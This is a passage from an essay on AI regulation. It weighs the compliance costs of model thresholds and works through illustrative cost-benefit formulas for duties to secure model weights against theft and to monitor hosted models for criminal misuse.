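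This is good evidence that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's budget. It is much weaker evidence that small developers drop or delay models as a result, because it consists of forecasts, assumptions and statements by firms that want exemptions. Researchers could test for a change in behaviour directly by checking whether developers train an unusual number of models with slightly fewer than 10^25 operations, as they should if the duties are a real burden. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives a reason to expect this pattern, since high costs and heavy fines together encourage companies to obey the letter of the Act while avoiding as much of it as they can.

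Thresholds already remove most of the compliance burden in the United States. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawmakers often use them to spare some organisations burdensome rules. A California Assembly committee called the duties in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. At that level, compliance costs like those The Future Society estimated would be about 1 percent of the training cost. The EU's upper tier starts lower, at models that cost tens of millions to train, according to the European Commission, and it has no revenue threshold.

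The American think tank ITIF warned in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that reporting rules could burden open-source projects most, because they lack a conventional owner who could file the reports. ITIF wanted thresholds based on performance instead of computing power.

Several measures reduce the fixed cost while keeping the duty. Under the EU code, small companies can ask the Commission's AI Office for help with monitoring. They can also keep their weights with a cloud company, so that many customers share the cost of security. But a single break-in can then affect several customers at once, as happened at Fireworks AI.

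### When a theft duty pays

A duty to protect weights is worth having if the harm it prevents each year exceeds its yearly cost. In symbols, it pays if

p × r × h × t > yearly cost

where p is the chance of a theft in a year, r is the share of that risk the duty removes, h is the extra harm per year that criminals could do with the stolen model, and t is the head start in years. All the inputs in the table are invented.

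| Model | p | r | h | t | Benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead of free models | 5% | 60% | $100 million | 0.5 | $1.5 million |
| No better than a free model | 5% | 60% | $100 million | 0 | Nothing |
| Six months ahead, with a dangerous new ability | 5% | 60% | $5 billion | 0.5 | $75 million |

A benefit of $1.5 million would pay for about three of the most expensive specialists in The Future Society's estimate, so hiring ten would cost more than it saved. For the model with the dangerous new ability, the same ten would save far more than they cost. For the second model, no level of security is worth buying on these grounds, although the risk of stolen personal data could still justify some.

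The evidence is strongest for the head start. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, the benefit in the first row is between $1 million and $1.75 million. But the formula should use the average head start at the moment of theft, which is shorter than the head start on release day. A model that begins six months ahead and loses its lead steadily is three months ahead on average over that period. A developer that releases a new model every six months would therefore get a benefit of about $750,000 from protecting its latest one. Thieves might also take a model before its release, when its head start is longest, which supports the American laws' focus on unreleased weights.

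The chance of theft is much harder to estimate. A few leaks are public, but nobody knows how many thefts developers have missed or kept quiet, or how many models were worth stealing. The share of risk a duty removes depends on how secure the developer already is. The speaker in *Security* guessed that most frontier developers were finishing RAND's second level and moving towards the third. A law that requires the third level would remove a good deal of risk at such a company, but almost none at one that has already reached it. It would have done little to prevent the LLaMA and Mistral leaks unless it covered the outsiders who held copies.

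Extra harm determines the result whenever there is a head start, because its plausible values vary far more than those of the other inputs. Americans reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025. A single mid-sized model that added $100 million a year would raise that total by about a ninth, which seems high when free models already do most of what fraudsters want. Extra harm of $5 billion would require something new, such as reliable attacks on well-protected browsers, or one very large disaster.

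A regulator can work backwards from the cost to find how large h must be, instead of estimating it exactly. If security costs $3 million a year and the other inputs stay at 5 percent, 60 percent and half a year, the duty is worth its cost once h exceeds $200 million. The regulator then only has to decide whether the model could plausibly add more harm than that. By the same calculation, ordinary crime can't justify the highest level of security. If a $20 billion facility lasts ten years, the potential extra harm from a single model inside it would have to be about $133 billion a year to justify the cost. Only the risk of war, espionage or catastrophe, or a plan to share the facility among many developers, can justify spending that much.

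Developers have their own reasons to protect a model that cost millions to train. They still tend to spend too little on security, as IFP and IAPS both argue, because a company doesn't pay for the harm a thief does to others. IFP adds that a company falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't. A legal duty would add most where the developer loses little from a theft and the public loses a lot.

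### When a misuse duty pays

For a hosted model, the equivalent calculation is

harm prevented per year = harm through the service × share blocked × share of blocked criminals who do not switch models

Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals do $50 million of harm a year through a service, that account checks and monitoring would block half of it, and that a fifth of the blocked criminals would give up. The duty then prevents $5 million of harm a year ($50 million × 0.5 × 0.2). This understates the benefit a little, because it leaves out any effect on the other four-fifths, some of whom will lose time or end up with a worse model.

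Most results depend on the share of offenders who don't switch to another model. At 2 percent the benefit falls to $500,000, and at 80 percent it rises to $20 million. The evidence suggests that this share varies widely between types of offender. The card thief moved from one open-weight model to another in the middle of a campaign, so the share for professionals like him should be near the bottom of the range. Many people who asked Grok for sexualised images seem to have stopped when X began to charge, so the share for casual offenders should be much nearer the top. The share for forum members who complained that downloaded models were slow and hard to run is probably in between. A regulator would therefore expect a larger benefit from monitoring an image tool on a social network than from monitoring a coding model that professional criminals use.

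Providers can measure the share blocked more directly, by hiring testers to behave like criminals or by comparing abuse before and after a change. The counts of Grok's images before and after X tightened its limits are a rough example of such a comparison, since the two counts used different methods. Harm through the service is harder to estimate, because the provider sees the criminal's requests but not the victim's losses. Fraud reports rarely identify the model used, so providers and police would have to combine their records.

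Providers could also compare the payment details of banned customers in those combined records to learn how many reappeared at another company within a month. They would miss anyone who switched to running a model on a private computer, but police could find some of those people by examining seized machines.

The share of criminals who give up also depends on whether other providers have the same duty. A criminal banned by one company can open an account with another, but if every hosted service blocks the same requests, the only alternatives are a private machine or a lax service abroad. If that raised the share who give up from 20 to 40 percent, the benefit in the example would double to $10 million even if no provider's monitoring improved. This is the best economic reason to put the duty in law instead of leaving it to each company, and to include services that resell access to other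 companies' models.

The same calculation works for banks. British victims lost £576 million to authorised fraud in 2025. If a new duty on banks blocked 5 percent of it, and half of the blocked fraudsters found no other way to get the money, the duty would prevent about £14 million of losses a year. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether the fraudsters had used AI. Nobody has shown that criminals blocked by payee checks switched to investment and romance scams and caused Britain's record losses to them, but banks hold the account records that could settle the question.
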